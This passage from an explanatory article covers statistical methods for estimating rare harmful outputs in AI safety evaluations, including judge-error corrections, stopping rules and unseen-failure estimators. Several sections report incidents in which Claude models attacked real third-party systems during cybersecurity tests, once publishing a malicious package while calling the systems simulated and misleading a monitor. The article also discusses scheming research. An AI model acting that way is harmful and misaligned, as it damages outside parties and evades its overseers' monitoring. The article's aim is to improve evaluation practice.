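| 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 99 | 0.010% |

The rule barely changes the estimate when a model has a single common failure, because that failure will appear about 100 times. But an evaluator who used the rule to compare that model with the one that has 1,000 failure types would conclude that the second was ten times safer, even though both give users harmful outputs equally often.

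The estimate also rises with the number of runs. For the model with 1,000 types, it would be about 0.01% after 1,000 runs, 0.1% after 10,000 and 0.63% after 100,000. A developer who ran more tests on a new version than on the old one might think the model had become more dangerous even if its failure rate had not changed. The estimate also depends on how the evaluator defines a failure type. If the evaluator merged the 1,000 narrow types into ten broad ones of equal size, the rule would discard almost no failures.

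Discarding singletons makes the estimated total rate of harmful behaviour ten times too low in this example, even though it makes the estimate for each discarded type more accurate. A type seen once gets an estimated rate of 1 in 10,000, which is ten times too high, so zero would be closer to the truth. But about 905 types never appear in the test, and the evaluator implicitly estimates their rates as zero. The overestimates for the types seen once make up for these underestimates. Discarding singletons also removes the counts that Good-Turing estimation uses to estimate how much harmful behaviour the test has missed.

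### One response against 10,000

In the repeated-sampling experiment by Angell and colleagues, the share of requests with a harmful response rose from 1.6% with greedy sampling to 74.0% with 10,000 samples for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B. The 0.3% was a single request. An evaluator who dismissed it as noise would have reported that the model refused everything, but repeated sampling produced harmful responses to 56 requests. Even a few hundred samples per request, which Angell and colleagues say some other safety evaluations use, would miss many of these. A harmful response with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 95% chance of not appearing in 500 samples.

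In the experiment, the safety ranking of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B also changed with the number of samples. The two models tied on greedy responses. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples per request it had responded harmfully to more. This is probably because more requests have a very small chance of eliciting a harmful response from Llama-3.1-8B, and these failures usually appear only after many samples. Discarding rare failures would therefore understate Llama-3.1-8B's risk under persistent attack.

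These percentages count the requests that produced at least one harmful response, so a request that fails half the time counts the same as one that fails once in 10,000 runs. If each of the roughly 230 requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered harmfully had failed only once in 10,000 runs, the model's average failure rate across all 313 requests would be about 0.007%, far below the greedy figure of 1.6%. The rise from 1.6% to 74.0% shows that many more requests can produce harmful responses than did so in the greedy test. It doesn't show that the greedy test underestimated the failure rate, let alone by a factor of 46.

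### Stopping at the first failure

Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose an evaluator keeps running conversations until she sees a harmful output. She stops at run *N* and reports a failure rate of 1/*N*. If the true rate is *p*, the average of her estimate over many such searches is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\right] = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{n}\,p(1-p)^{n-1} = \frac{-p\ln p}{1-p}.$$

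For a true rate of 0.1%, the average estimate is 0.69%, about 6.9 times too high. For a true rate of one in a million, the average is 13.8 times too high. Early failures cause much of the excess. At a true rate of 0.1%, half of all searches end by run 693 and give estimates of at least 0.14%. The 1% of searches that end within ten runs give estimates of 10% or more and account for over 40% of the average.

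The evaluator can avoid this bias by deciding in advance to continue until she has seen *k* failures, where *k* is at least 2. If the last one comes at run *N*, an unbiased estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{k-1}{N-1}.$$

*Asymptotically Optimum Estimation of a Probability in Inverse Binomial Sampling* (Mendo, 2010) traces the rule of stopping after a set number of failures to Haldane in 1945, and notes that the estimator has the smallest variance of any unbiased one. The formula subtracts one from both the failure count and the run count because the last run is always a failure under this rule. For example, if the tenth failure comes at run 8,000, the estimate is 9/7,999, or 0.113%, instead of 10/8,000, or 0.125%.

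If an evaluator keeps running tests until *k* failures occur, and failures are rare, the standard error is about 1/√(*k* − 2) of the true rate, or 35% with ten failures. This relative error hardly depends on the rate, whereas with a fixed number of runs it grows as failures become rarer. *Estimation of a probability with optimum guaranteed confidence in inverse binomial sampling* (2008) studies how confident an evaluator can be that such an estimate is within a chosen factor of the true rate, whatever that rate is. The drawback is that the method can require many runs. At a failure rate of one in a million, seeing ten failures would take ten million runs on average.

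An evaluator who stopped at the first failure can still calculate a valid bound. If that failure came at run 1,000, the previous 999 runs were clean, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.30%. If she had planned 1,000 runs from the start and seen one failure, the bound would be 0.47%. Readers checking a confidence bound therefore need to know when the evaluator had planned to stop. A Bayesian interval is the same under both plans, because the likelihood has the same shape.

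### Publishing only the striking cases

Selective publication can exaggerate failure rates even when each team counts correctly. If 100 teams each run 1,000 conversations with a model whose true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, about ten teams will see at least one failure. If only those teams publish, their average estimate will be about 0.105%, more than ten times the true rate. Combining the results of all 100 teams would give about ten failures in 100,000 conversations, which matches the true rate.

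*The Instability of Safety* has a similar problem when it estimates how many attempts an attacker would need. The median is two, but it covers only the 454 combinations of prompt and model that produced at least one compliant response in 20 runs. A prompt with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a compliant response on each run would get into that group only 2% of the time. If it did, its measured rate would be at least 1 in 20, which is at least 50 times the true rate. The median therefore describes prompts that fail fairly easily and can't be applied to rare failures.

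*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticises research on AI "scheming", in which models deceive people or pursue goals of their own, for relying too much on anecdotes. It compares this work with earlier attempts to teach apes language, which caused excitement but failed, partly because of researcher bias and a lack of rigour. It recommends control conditions, such as running the same task without the instruction that might have prompted the behaviour. A single genuine transcript can still show that a behaviour is possible. To estimate how often it happens, readers need to know how many runs the researchers did and how they chose which ones to publish.

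### When it is reasonable to leave a failure out

The best case for discarding one-off failures is that a single event is a poor guide to what to do next. Engineers can't easily test a fix for a failure they can't reproduce, and the judge may have made a mistake. Zero may also be the more accurate estimate. If the true rate is below 0.05%, 0% is closer to it than the observed 0.1% is, and an evaluator with long experience of similar models might have good reason to expect a rate that low.

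But she can use that experience without discarding the failure. The informed prior in the previous section, based on one failure in 10,000 earlier runs, gives an estimate of 0.018% after one failure in 1,000 new runs. A team with limited time can fix recurring failures first and still include one-off failures in its estimate of the rate.

Some runs should be excluded, such as those in which the testing software crashed. The evaluator should write the rule for excluding them before she sees any results. The rule should list specific defects that she can check without knowing whether the output was harmful, and she should apply it to passes and failures alike. If she reviews only the harmful outputs and removes the doubtful ones, the estimated rate can only go down. She should also write down in advance when testing will stop, who will decide unclear cases and whether excluded runs will be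 replaced.

Excluding every response on which two judges disagree is not entirely neutral. In *The Instability of Safety*, this exclusion reduced the share of prompts with changing labels from 26.8% to 17.5%. According to the paper, some of the removed variation may be real variation in the model's behaviour, because borderline responses are also the ones that judges are likely to disagree about.

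The evaluator should publish the number of exclusions and the reason for each. *The Instability of Safety* reports that its comparison of two judges left out 35 of 35,040 responses because a judge had returned an invalid label. Excluding 0.1% of responses makes little difference to a study of labels that change on a quarter of prompts, but it can matter a great deal when failures are rare. If the evaluator found one failure in 1,000 conversations and had to exclude one of the others, her estimate would be 0.1% if the excluded conversation was harmless and 0.2% if it was harmful, so she should report both.

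## How can an evaluator tell a real one-off failure from a false alarm?

The best reason to doubt a one-off failure is that the judge may have mislabelled a harmless output. A judge's sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless outputs that it passes. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, and the model's true failure rate is 1 in 10,000. In 100,000 conversations, the model will produce about ten harmful outputs, and the judge will flag about nine of them. It will also flag about 100 harmless ones. Only about 9 of its 109 flags, or 8%, will be correct.

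This judge raises one false alarm per 1,000 conversations on average, so an evaluator who runs a test of that size should expect about one flag even if the model never fails. The table shows how the share of flags that are real depends on the failure rate, with sensitivity fixed at 90%.

| True failure rate | Real flags at 99.9% specificity | Real flags at 99.99% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 99% |
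| 1 in 1,000 | 47% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8% | 47% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% | 8% |

Many judges are much worse than this. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 model judges on conversations between people and AI companions, and the judges wrongly flagged between 3% and 90% of the harmless ones. For *SARSteer* (2025), people labelled 500 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge missed 3 of the 186 harmful responses but flagged 43 of the 314 harmless ones, often because the topic sounded dangerous. False alarms are probably rarer in ordinary conversations, but even a 1% rate would give ten in a test of 1,000 conversations.

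Repeated sampling gives a judge more chances to be wrong. If each harmless prompt is sampled 10,000 times, a judge that wrongly flags no more than 1% of those prompts can raise only about one false alarm per million responses.

### Correcting the measured rate

If the evaluator knows how often her judge errs, she can correct for it. The share of outputs that the judge flags, *f*, is a mixture of real failures and false alarms:

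$$f = \text{Se}\cdot r + (1-\text{Sp})(1-r),$$

where *r* is the failure rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. Solving for *r* gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which dates from 1978:

$$\hat r = \frac{\hat f + \text{Sp} - 1}{\text{Se} + \text{Sp} - 1}.$$

With 109 flags in 100,000 conversations, the numerator is 0.00009 and the denominator is 0.899, so the corrected rate is 1 in 10,000, which matches the true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction for model judges. They also show that an imperfect judge's raw score overstates low failure rates and understates high ones. For the judge in this example, false alarms and missed failures cancel out at a true failure rate of about 1%.

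When failures are rare, a small error in the judge's assumed specificity can greatly change the corrected rate. If the specificity were 99.89%, the judge would flag about 119 conversations, and an evaluator who still assumed 99.9% would get a corrected rate of 0.021%, about twice the true rate. If it were 99.91%, there would be about 99 flags and the corrected rate would be slightly below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such negative results to zero. Its classifier had an estimated specificity of 96.8%, based on 94 examples, so the study would have set the corrected rate to zero for any flag rate below 3.2%.

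To measure specificity precisely enough, with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points, people would have to label about 100,000 harmless responses. Reading the 109 flagged responses would take far less work.

The correction gives a failure rate of exactly zero for one flag in 1,000 conversations and 0.11% for two. Lee and colleagues also provide a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty about the judge. If people had checked the judge on 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful responses and found the error rates assumed here, one flag would give an interval of 0 to 0.59%, compared with 0.0025% to 0.56% for a perfect judge. The upper end hardly changes, but the interval now includes zero, so one flag no longer shows that the model ever fails.

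Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking the formula's denominator, Youden's *J*, because the corrected estimate becomes unstable when *J* is small. For rare failures, the evaluator also needs to compare the false-alarm rate with the failure rate she is trying to measure, because the estimate can be unstable even when *J* is large. In this example *J* is 0.90, but an error of 0.01 points in the specificity doubled the estimate.

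The evaluator also can't safely use a judge's error rates from a test of another model. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works on new data if the judge's errors depend only on whether a response is correct. But when Fiedler tested a judge on biology questions, *J* was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's.

Other methods use a human-labelled sample to estimate how often flagged and unflagged responses are real failures. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the formula for one of them. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 responses has a 90% chance of containing no failures. The method would then estimate a rate of zero, however many responses the judge had flagged.

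A judge that flags nothing may have missed real failures, so the evaluator can put an upper bound on the true failure rate only if she knows the judge's sensitivity, the share of failures it catches. With no flags in 1,000 runs, a judge that catches one failure in five gives a 95% upper bound of about 1.5%, five times the bound for a perfect judge. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which found that a judge missed most of the faults in a deployed agent's conversations, concludes that a flag rate near zero is uninformative about the true rate. That goes a little too far when the sensitivity is known.

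### Reviewing what the judge flagged

When there are only a few flags, the evaluator should have people read them all. Suppose a reviewer recognises 98% of real failures, wrongly confirms 2% of false alarms, and makes mistakes independently of the judge. Her confirmation would raise the probability that a flag is real from 8% to 82%. Confirmation by a second, equally reliable reviewer would raise it above 99% if the two reviewers' mistakes were also independent, but both may well misread the same ambiguous response.

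A second model is a cheaper check, but its disagreement doesn't prove the first judge wrong. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, had a second judge review 140,000 failures from six months of automatic evaluations. The second judge failed to corroborate 94% of them. The company then changed some of its judge models and rewrote instructions to reserve a failing verdict for clear, serious cases. For many checks, it also required the same judge to fail a response in several separate runs. On a set of test cases, 24 of 4,002 flags were confirmed failures before the changes, compared with 43 of 88 afterwards.

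Repeated verdicts from one judge can share the same error. MagicSchool's check for incomplete answers flagged 20 responses, each after five failing verdicts in a row, and manual inspection found that all 20 were false alarms. Requiring agreement can also hide real failures. If a judge had an independent 90% chance of catching a subtle failure in each run, requiring five out of five failing verdicts would miss 41% of such failures. Rohlfs and colleagues tested for missed failures by planting 570 severe ones, and the new system caught them all. But they had designed those cases to be unambiguous, so the result is weak evidence about subtle failures.

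Reviewers can also dismiss flags too quickly. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested whether AI systems repeated a false claim that the researchers had introduced. When a judge flagged an answer that had avoided the claim, the automatic scoring counted the flag as a false alarm. People reviewed 25 of these cases and found no genuine false alarms. In 22, the judge had correctly spotted some other error. The researchers chose the cases to learn why the labels disagreed, so the sample doesn't show how often such flags are correct. An evaluator who checks only for the expected failure may dismiss a real failure of another kind.

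A reviewer assessing an agent needs the complete transcript, including tool calls and their results, because the agent may have described a harmful action without taking it, or taken one without mentioning it. The agent's explanation can also mislead a judge. Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems on a transcript in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real computer systems while writing that they were simulated. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions with this reasoning included and about 50% without it. It is therefore better for reviewers to assess the actions before reading the model's reasons for them.

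### Why rerunning is a weak test

After a surprising failure, an evaluator can run the same prompt again. If each run has a 1 in 5,000 chance of producing the failure, there is a 98% chance that it won't reappear in 100 reruns. A false alarm would usually give the same result, so the reruns should hardly change her mind about whether the failure was real. She would need about 15,000 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it again.

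An evaluator learns more from rerunning the prompt if the failure recurs, provided the judge isn't just making the same mistake about similar responses. Reruns without a failure mainly put an upper bound on how often the prompt produces one. After 100 such reruns, the 95% upper bound on that probability is about 3%. The evaluator should leave the original failure out of this calculation, because she chose the prompt for having failed.

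Long agent episodes are harder still to reproduce, because a rerun may never reach the situation in which the agent went wrong. It is better to keep the transcript up to a point just before the harmful act and sample many continuations from there. Suppose an agent gets into a situation in 1 of every 1,000 episodes and then acts harmfully 40% of the time. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 2,500, so 100 complete reruns would show no failures 96% of the time, but 100 continuations from the saved transcript would show about 40 failures. The evaluator still has to estimate separately how often the agent reaches that situation.

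### Anthropic's edited transcripts

Anthropic used this method in a 2026 assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real third-party systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had to find a hidden piece of information on a practice target. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The effects on outside companies ruled out a judge's labelling error, but it was harder to establish why the models had done it.

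Faults in the tests partly explained these failures. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. It tried seven more times before the session ended. In another incident, the target shut down while an internal research model was still working on it. When Anthropic replayed that episode with a working way to quit, the model quit every time within four turns of finding the target gone. A fault like this changes what evaluators can conclude about the model from a failure, but it doesn't turn a real failure into a false alarm, because agents in ordinary use will also meet broken tools and impossible tasks.

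Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models often called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning. It later decided that it had relied too much on that reasoning. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. To test whether the model did this because it believed it was in a simulation, researchers edited the transcript at two points before the attack, adding signs that the systems were either real or fake, and sampled new continuations.

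When the model was about to commit to the plan, evidence that the systems were real raised the share of continuations in which it said they were, or might be, real from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. If the model had been attacking because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made attacks less common. It stopped using its original route only when the transcript included an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of continuations, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5 was reckless and read the evidence in a biased way. A milder reading is that the model needed near-certainty before it would stop, which would still be dangerous in an agent that can reach real systems.

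Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, and changing one feature at a time gave a different explanation for this case. When Opus 4.7 was given further evidence that the company was real, 67% of continuations still engaged the company's systems, compared with 69% before. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and most of those continuations only read data. A firmer instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7 already treated the company as real, so its behaviour depended on whether it had reason to think the attack was authorised.

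Resampling can also show that a model behaved well by chance. The internal research model had stopped its attack after recognising the name of a real company. When researchers at Anthropic resampled from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, and it never stopped within ten actions when the company name was made up. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would still have about a 50% chance of continuing the attack after 120 actions. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the attack could last much longer.

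These experiments also have weaknesses. Another model simulated the computer systems' responses, and the saved transcripts already contained bad behaviour that the tested model might simply have continued. Model judges labelled most of the results, so Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in the absolute rates. Comparisons are more reliable if a judge has the same sensitivity and specificity in both conditions, because its false alarms then cancel out and the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by *J*. But an edit that makes a system look simulated might also affect the judge's labels, and then the errors would not cancel out.

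### A stable tendency or scatter?

Even a confirmed failure may be a chance slip that is weak evidence of what the model will do next. One way to check is to build new situations that share the important features of the original. Anthropic did this with an automated system that wrote and ran simulated cybersecurity tasks, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. This result makes the original incident hard to dismiss as a fluke, but it doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary use, because the system was designed to provoke bad behaviour.

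Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, proposed a general way to measure how consistent a model's errors are. They sampled at least 30 answers to most questions and split the error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. The share of the error that comes from variance is called "error-incoherence". A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, and one whose errors cancel out on average scores 1.

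Hägele and colleagues tested several models from 2025 on science and general-knowledge questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions but somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. They expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

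Applied to rare failures, the measure has a serious limitation. Score a harmful output as 1 and a harmless one as 0, with 0 as the correct answer. For a prompt with elicitation probability *p*, the squared bias is *p*², the variance is *p*(1 − *p*) and the total error is *p*. The error-incoherence is therefore

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{p} = 1-p.$$

If a model fails on a prompt once in 1,000 runs, variance makes up 99.9% of its error. A model that deliberately sabotaged one run in 1,000, chosen at random, would get the same score as a model that slipped by accident just as often. The measure can therefore separate prompts on which a model always fails from those on which it rarely does, but it can't show why a rare failure happened. With only 30 samples, an evaluator would miss either kind of failure 97% of the time.

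RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that the paper shifts from this technical meaning of incoherence to the everyday one. A model whose rare errors are nearly all variance could still pursue goals that people don't want. He adds that a small model may be consistently wrong because it lacks ability, which isn't evidence about its goals. In replies to the essay, members of the research team accepted that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and they revised their blog post. They defended the main finding and argued that a deceptive model would count as biased, because it would consistently bring about a particular unwanted outcome. That argument holds for a model that acts on its aims every time, but if a model rarely acted on them, the resulting errors would look like variance.

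Kinne's *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* (2026) raises the opposite worry, that a model's answers might stay consistent while drifting away from the truth. The measure would record this drift as bias when the correct answer is known, so Kinne overstates the problem for benchmark questions. The objection is stronger for open-ended work, which has no answer key.

Answers may also vary more after longer reasoning because of the question itself, whichever model is answering. Hägele and colleagues tried to rule out the question's difficulty as the cause by comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* replies that a long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the possible answers than a short one.

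To find the cause of a failure, evaluators have to change something and see whether the behaviour changes. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests repeating the relevant safety information just before the decision, to see whether the model had lost track of it. If that doesn't help, the evaluator can let the model ask for information it never looked for. The essay attributes any remaining failures to the model's values and predicts few of them.

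Anthropic gave Mythos 5 a test similar to the first. A reminder to stay within the task stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the decision, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. Instructions evidently had much less effect as the model carried on working. But the original prompt didn't specify which systems were off limits, so the reminder gave Mythos 5 a new rule, and the result can't show that the model had forgotten an existing one.

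## How much harmful behaviour has the evaluation not yet found?

An evaluator who has confirmed the failures her test found still doesn't know what it missed, just as a naturalist doesn't know which species she has yet to catch. In the early 1940s, after two years of trapping butterflies in British Malaya, Alexander Corbet asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he could expect to find on a second trip. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) distinguishes that question from two others: how many species exist in total, and how likely the next catch is to be a species nobody has caught before. The same questions apply to types of failure, and a large answer to one doesn't imply a large answer to another. For example, a model might have thousands of unseen failure types that together cause one harmful output in a million.

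### Why failures seen once matter most

Statisticians call the total probability of all the types not yet seen the missing mass. I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked out how to estimate it while breaking German Enigma ciphers in the Second World War, and Good published the method in 1953. If *f*<sub>1</sub> is the number of singletons, meaning failure types that appeared exactly once in *n* runs, the Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is

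$$\hat M = \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

The reason is that any of the *n* runs could have come last. The last run would have revealed a new failure type only if no other run had shown that type, making it a singleton. This holds for *f*<sub>1</sub> of the *n* runs, so *f*<sub>1</sub>/*n* is a natural estimate of the chance that the next run will reveal a new type.

The algebra agrees. If type *i* has probability *p<sub>i</sub>* per run, the averages are

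$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{f_1}{n}\right] = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[M] = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n}.$$

The two sums differ only by a factor of 1 − *p<sub>i</sub>* in each term, which is almost 1 for a rare type. On average the estimate is too high, by at most 1/*n*.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply this reasoning to training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, they expect a model that has had only its initial training to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They also state an error guarantee, which they take from work by McAllester and Ortiz. With probability at least 1 − *γ*,

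$$|M - \hat M| \le \frac{1}{n} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}}.$$

### Thirty harmful outputs in 2,000 conversations

Suppose an evaluator runs 2,000 conversations and finds 30 harmful outputs, which she sorts into 18 failure types. Twelve types appear once, three appear twice and three appear four times. The estimated missing mass is 12/2,000, so the next conversation has about a 0.6% chance of showing a new failure type.

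Her overall failure rate is 30/2,000, or 1.5%. Unseen types therefore account for about 40% of the harmful behaviour, and the types she has seen account for the other 60%, which is called the coverage. If the developer fixed all 18 types perfectly, the failure rate would still be about 0.6%.

If she had deleted the singletons as noise, she would have had 18 harmful outputs in six types, each seen at least twice. The same formulas would then give a missing mass of zero and a coverage of 100%. Dropping one-off failures lowers the estimated failure rate and also makes the test seem to have found every type of harmful behaviour when it has not.

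The guarantee that Kalai and colleagues state is too loose to help with only 2,000 runs. At 95% confidence it allows an error of 11 percentage points either way, so if the estimated missing mass is 0.6%, the true value could be anywhere from zero to 12%. She would need about 2.9 million runs to guarantee an error below 0.3 percentage points. Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2018), in *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice*, prove almost the same bound, and one just as wide, for a case closer to hers, in which only some items are of interest and the rest (here, harmless conversations) don't count.

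These bounds are loose because they hold for every possible distribution, including ones where unseen types are common. The typical error is much smaller. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, derive a formula for the average squared error, and when failures are rare it reduces to a standard error of about

$$\frac{\sqrt{f_1 + 2f_2}}{n},$$

where *f*<sub>2</sub> is the number of types seen exactly twice. In the example this is 0.2 percentage points, so the missing mass is probably between 0.2% and 1%. Applying the full formula to the 30 harmful outputs alone gives a standard error of about 12 points for the coverage, which could therefore plausibly be as low as 36% or as high as 84%.

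With one harmful output in 1,000 conversations, the estimated missing mass is 0.1%, the same as the estimated failure rate, so the estimated coverage is zero. Although the evaluator has found a failure, this is nearly right for the model described earlier with ten equally rare failure types, where nine-tenths of the risk remains after she has seen one. But if the model has only one type, the true missing mass is zero. She can't tell from one failure which kind of model she has, and the standard error is as large as the estimate.

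### How many types are left?

To estimate the number of unseen types, the evaluator also needs the types she has seen twice. The usual estimate, Chao1, goes back to a 1984 paper by the statistician Anne Chao:

$$\hat f_0 = \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}.$$

In the example this is 144/6, or 24 unseen types, which makes 42 in all.

The formula comes from assuming that all types are equally likely. If each type appears *λ* times on average, the chances of seeing it zero, one and two times are about *e*<sup>−*λ*</sup>, *λe*<sup>−*λ*</sup> and *λ*²*e*<sup>−*λ*</sup>/2. Squaring the second and dividing by twice the third gives the first. When types differ in probability, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality shows that the true number of unseen types is, on average, at least as large as the formula suggests. Chao1 is therefore a lower bound, and it can be far below the true number. If a model had 600 failure types,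 each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing in a conversation, about 12 of them would also appear exactly once in 2,000 conversations. If the six types seen more than once were more common and not among those 600, the counts would match the example, but nearly 600 types would still be unseen instead of 24. The missing mass would be about 0.6% in both cases, which makes it the more trustworthy figure.

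The two assumptions also give different forecasts of what more testing will find. A discovery curve plots the number of types found against the number of runs. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, extends such curves with a formula from ecology. Adapted to failure types, it predicts that *m* more runs will reveal

$$\hat f_0\left[1-\left(1-\frac{f_1}{n\hat f_0+f_1}\right)^{m}\right]$$

new types. For another 2,000 conversations this gives about nine, compared with 12 if there are 600 very rare types. For another 10,000 it gives 22, compared with 56. The curve has to level off at 42 types because Chao1 set the total there, so a flat forecast is not evidence that the failures are running out. Böhme cites advice from ecologists to forecast no further than twice the original sample size.

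For forecasts within that limit, Eriksson shows that the Good-Toulmin formula's worst-case squared error is at most twice the lowest achievable. The formula estimates how many new types a second test of the same length would find as the number of types seen once, minus the number seen twice, plus the number seen three times, and so on with alternating signs. Here that gives 12 − 3 + 0 − 3, or six new types, with a standard error of about four.

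### Two red teams

Capture-recapture estimates the total from the overlap between two searches. Suppose two red teams, groups who try to make a model misbehave, work separately. One finds 40 failure types, the other finds 30, and 12 types are on both lists. The first team found 12 of the second team's 30 types, or 40%. If it found 40% of all types too, its 40 types imply a total of

$$\hat N = \frac{40 \times 30}{12} = 100.$$

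Together the teams have found 58 types, which leaves about 42. Chance alone gives the total a standard error of about 19.

If both teams try the same ideas, perhaps because they read the same published jailbreaks, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. With 24 types in common instead of 12, the estimated total would be 50. The teams would already have found 46 types, so they might conclude that they were almost done.

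Two teams that never communicate can still find too many of the same failures for the estimate to be accurate, because some failures are easy for anyone to find. Suppose a model has 100 types of failure, of which 30 are easy to find and 70 are hard. If each team has an 80% chance of finding each easy type and a 10% chance of finding each hard one, each will find about 31 types, and about 20 of those will be the same. The estimated total will then be about 48, less than half the true number. If the teams instead divide up the work, so that one tests only chemistry questions and the other only hacking, they may find almost no failures in common, and the estimate will be far too high.

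The teams should share fewer blind spots if they cover the same scope with different methods, such as automated search for one and human experts for the other. Even then, the result is only a count of types, so the 42 missing ones could cause half of all harmful outputs or one in a million.

### When are two failures the same type?

All these estimates depend on how the evaluator sorts failures into types. Two responses that explain how to make different poisons could count as one type or two. The table shows how the estimates in the example change if she sorts a single pair of outputs differently, and what they are at the two extremes.

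| How she sorts the 30 outputs | Seen once | Seen twice | Missing mass | Coverage | Chao1 unseen types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 12 | 3 | 0.6% | 60% | 24 |
| She merges two singletons | 10 | 4 | 0.5% | 67% | 12.5 |
| She splits one type seen twice | 14 | 2 | 0.7% | 53% | 49 |
| Every output is its own type | 30 | 0 | 1.5% | 0% | no estimate |
| All outputs are one type | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% | no estimate |

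Deciding whether two responses count as the same type can halve or double the estimated number of unseen types, while the missing mass changes by only 0.1 points. Across all possible definitions of a type, though, coverage can be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The evaluator should choose the sorting rule before she sees the results, and the rule should match how developers would fix the failures. For example, the two poison responses should count as one type if a single fix would remove both.

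False alarms have a similar effect, because a judge's odd mistakes often resemble nothing else in the sample and are counted as singletons. If three of the 12 singletons were harmless, the estimated missing mass would drop to 0.45% and the Chao1 estimate would drop from 24 to 13.5.

Two recent studies of language models needed a sorting rule of this kind, although they counted things other than harmful behaviour. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied how much better a prompt could get. They collected short phrases that improve a model's performance when added to a prompt, and used Chao's method to estimate how many they had not yet found. They broke phrases down until any smaller piece had no effect, and treated two phrases as the same if enough of their words overlapped. This rule can count one idea in two wordings as two singletons,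 which raises the estimate, or merge different ideas that use similar words, which lowers it. An evaluator who matched harmful outputs by their wording would have the same problem.

Spangher and colleagues use a corrected version of Chao1, *f*<sub>1</sub>(*f*<sub>1</sub> − 1)/(2(*f*<sub>2</sub> + 1)), which also works when no type appears twice. For the 2,000 conversations, it gives 16.5 unseen types instead of 24. They also warn that their estimates cover only what their sources of phrases could eventually produce. Likewise, no estimate from a red team's results includes failures that its methods could never trigger.

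Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, estimated how many mathematical theorems models could produce but hadn't yet. They made 30,000 requests for 20 theorems each, checked the answers against reference sites and merged different names for the same result. When they accepted only names containing the word "theorem", ChatGPT-4o had produced 702 of an estimated 1,189, or 59%. When they also accepted lemmas, laws, formulas and similar results, it had produced 974 of an estimated 2,410, or 40%. The broader rule changed what counted rather than dividing the same items more finely, but it again changed the measured completeness substantially. For Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the share from 38% to 48%, so the direction of the change isn't predictable either.

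The totals are less certain than they look. Li and colleagues forecast what a hundred times as many answers would reveal. According to Eriksson, the data alone can support forecasts only up to a multiple that grows with the logarithm of the sample size, which is about 13 for 600,000 answers. Forecasting beyond that multiple requires an assumption about how quickly types become rarer.

### What software testers have learned

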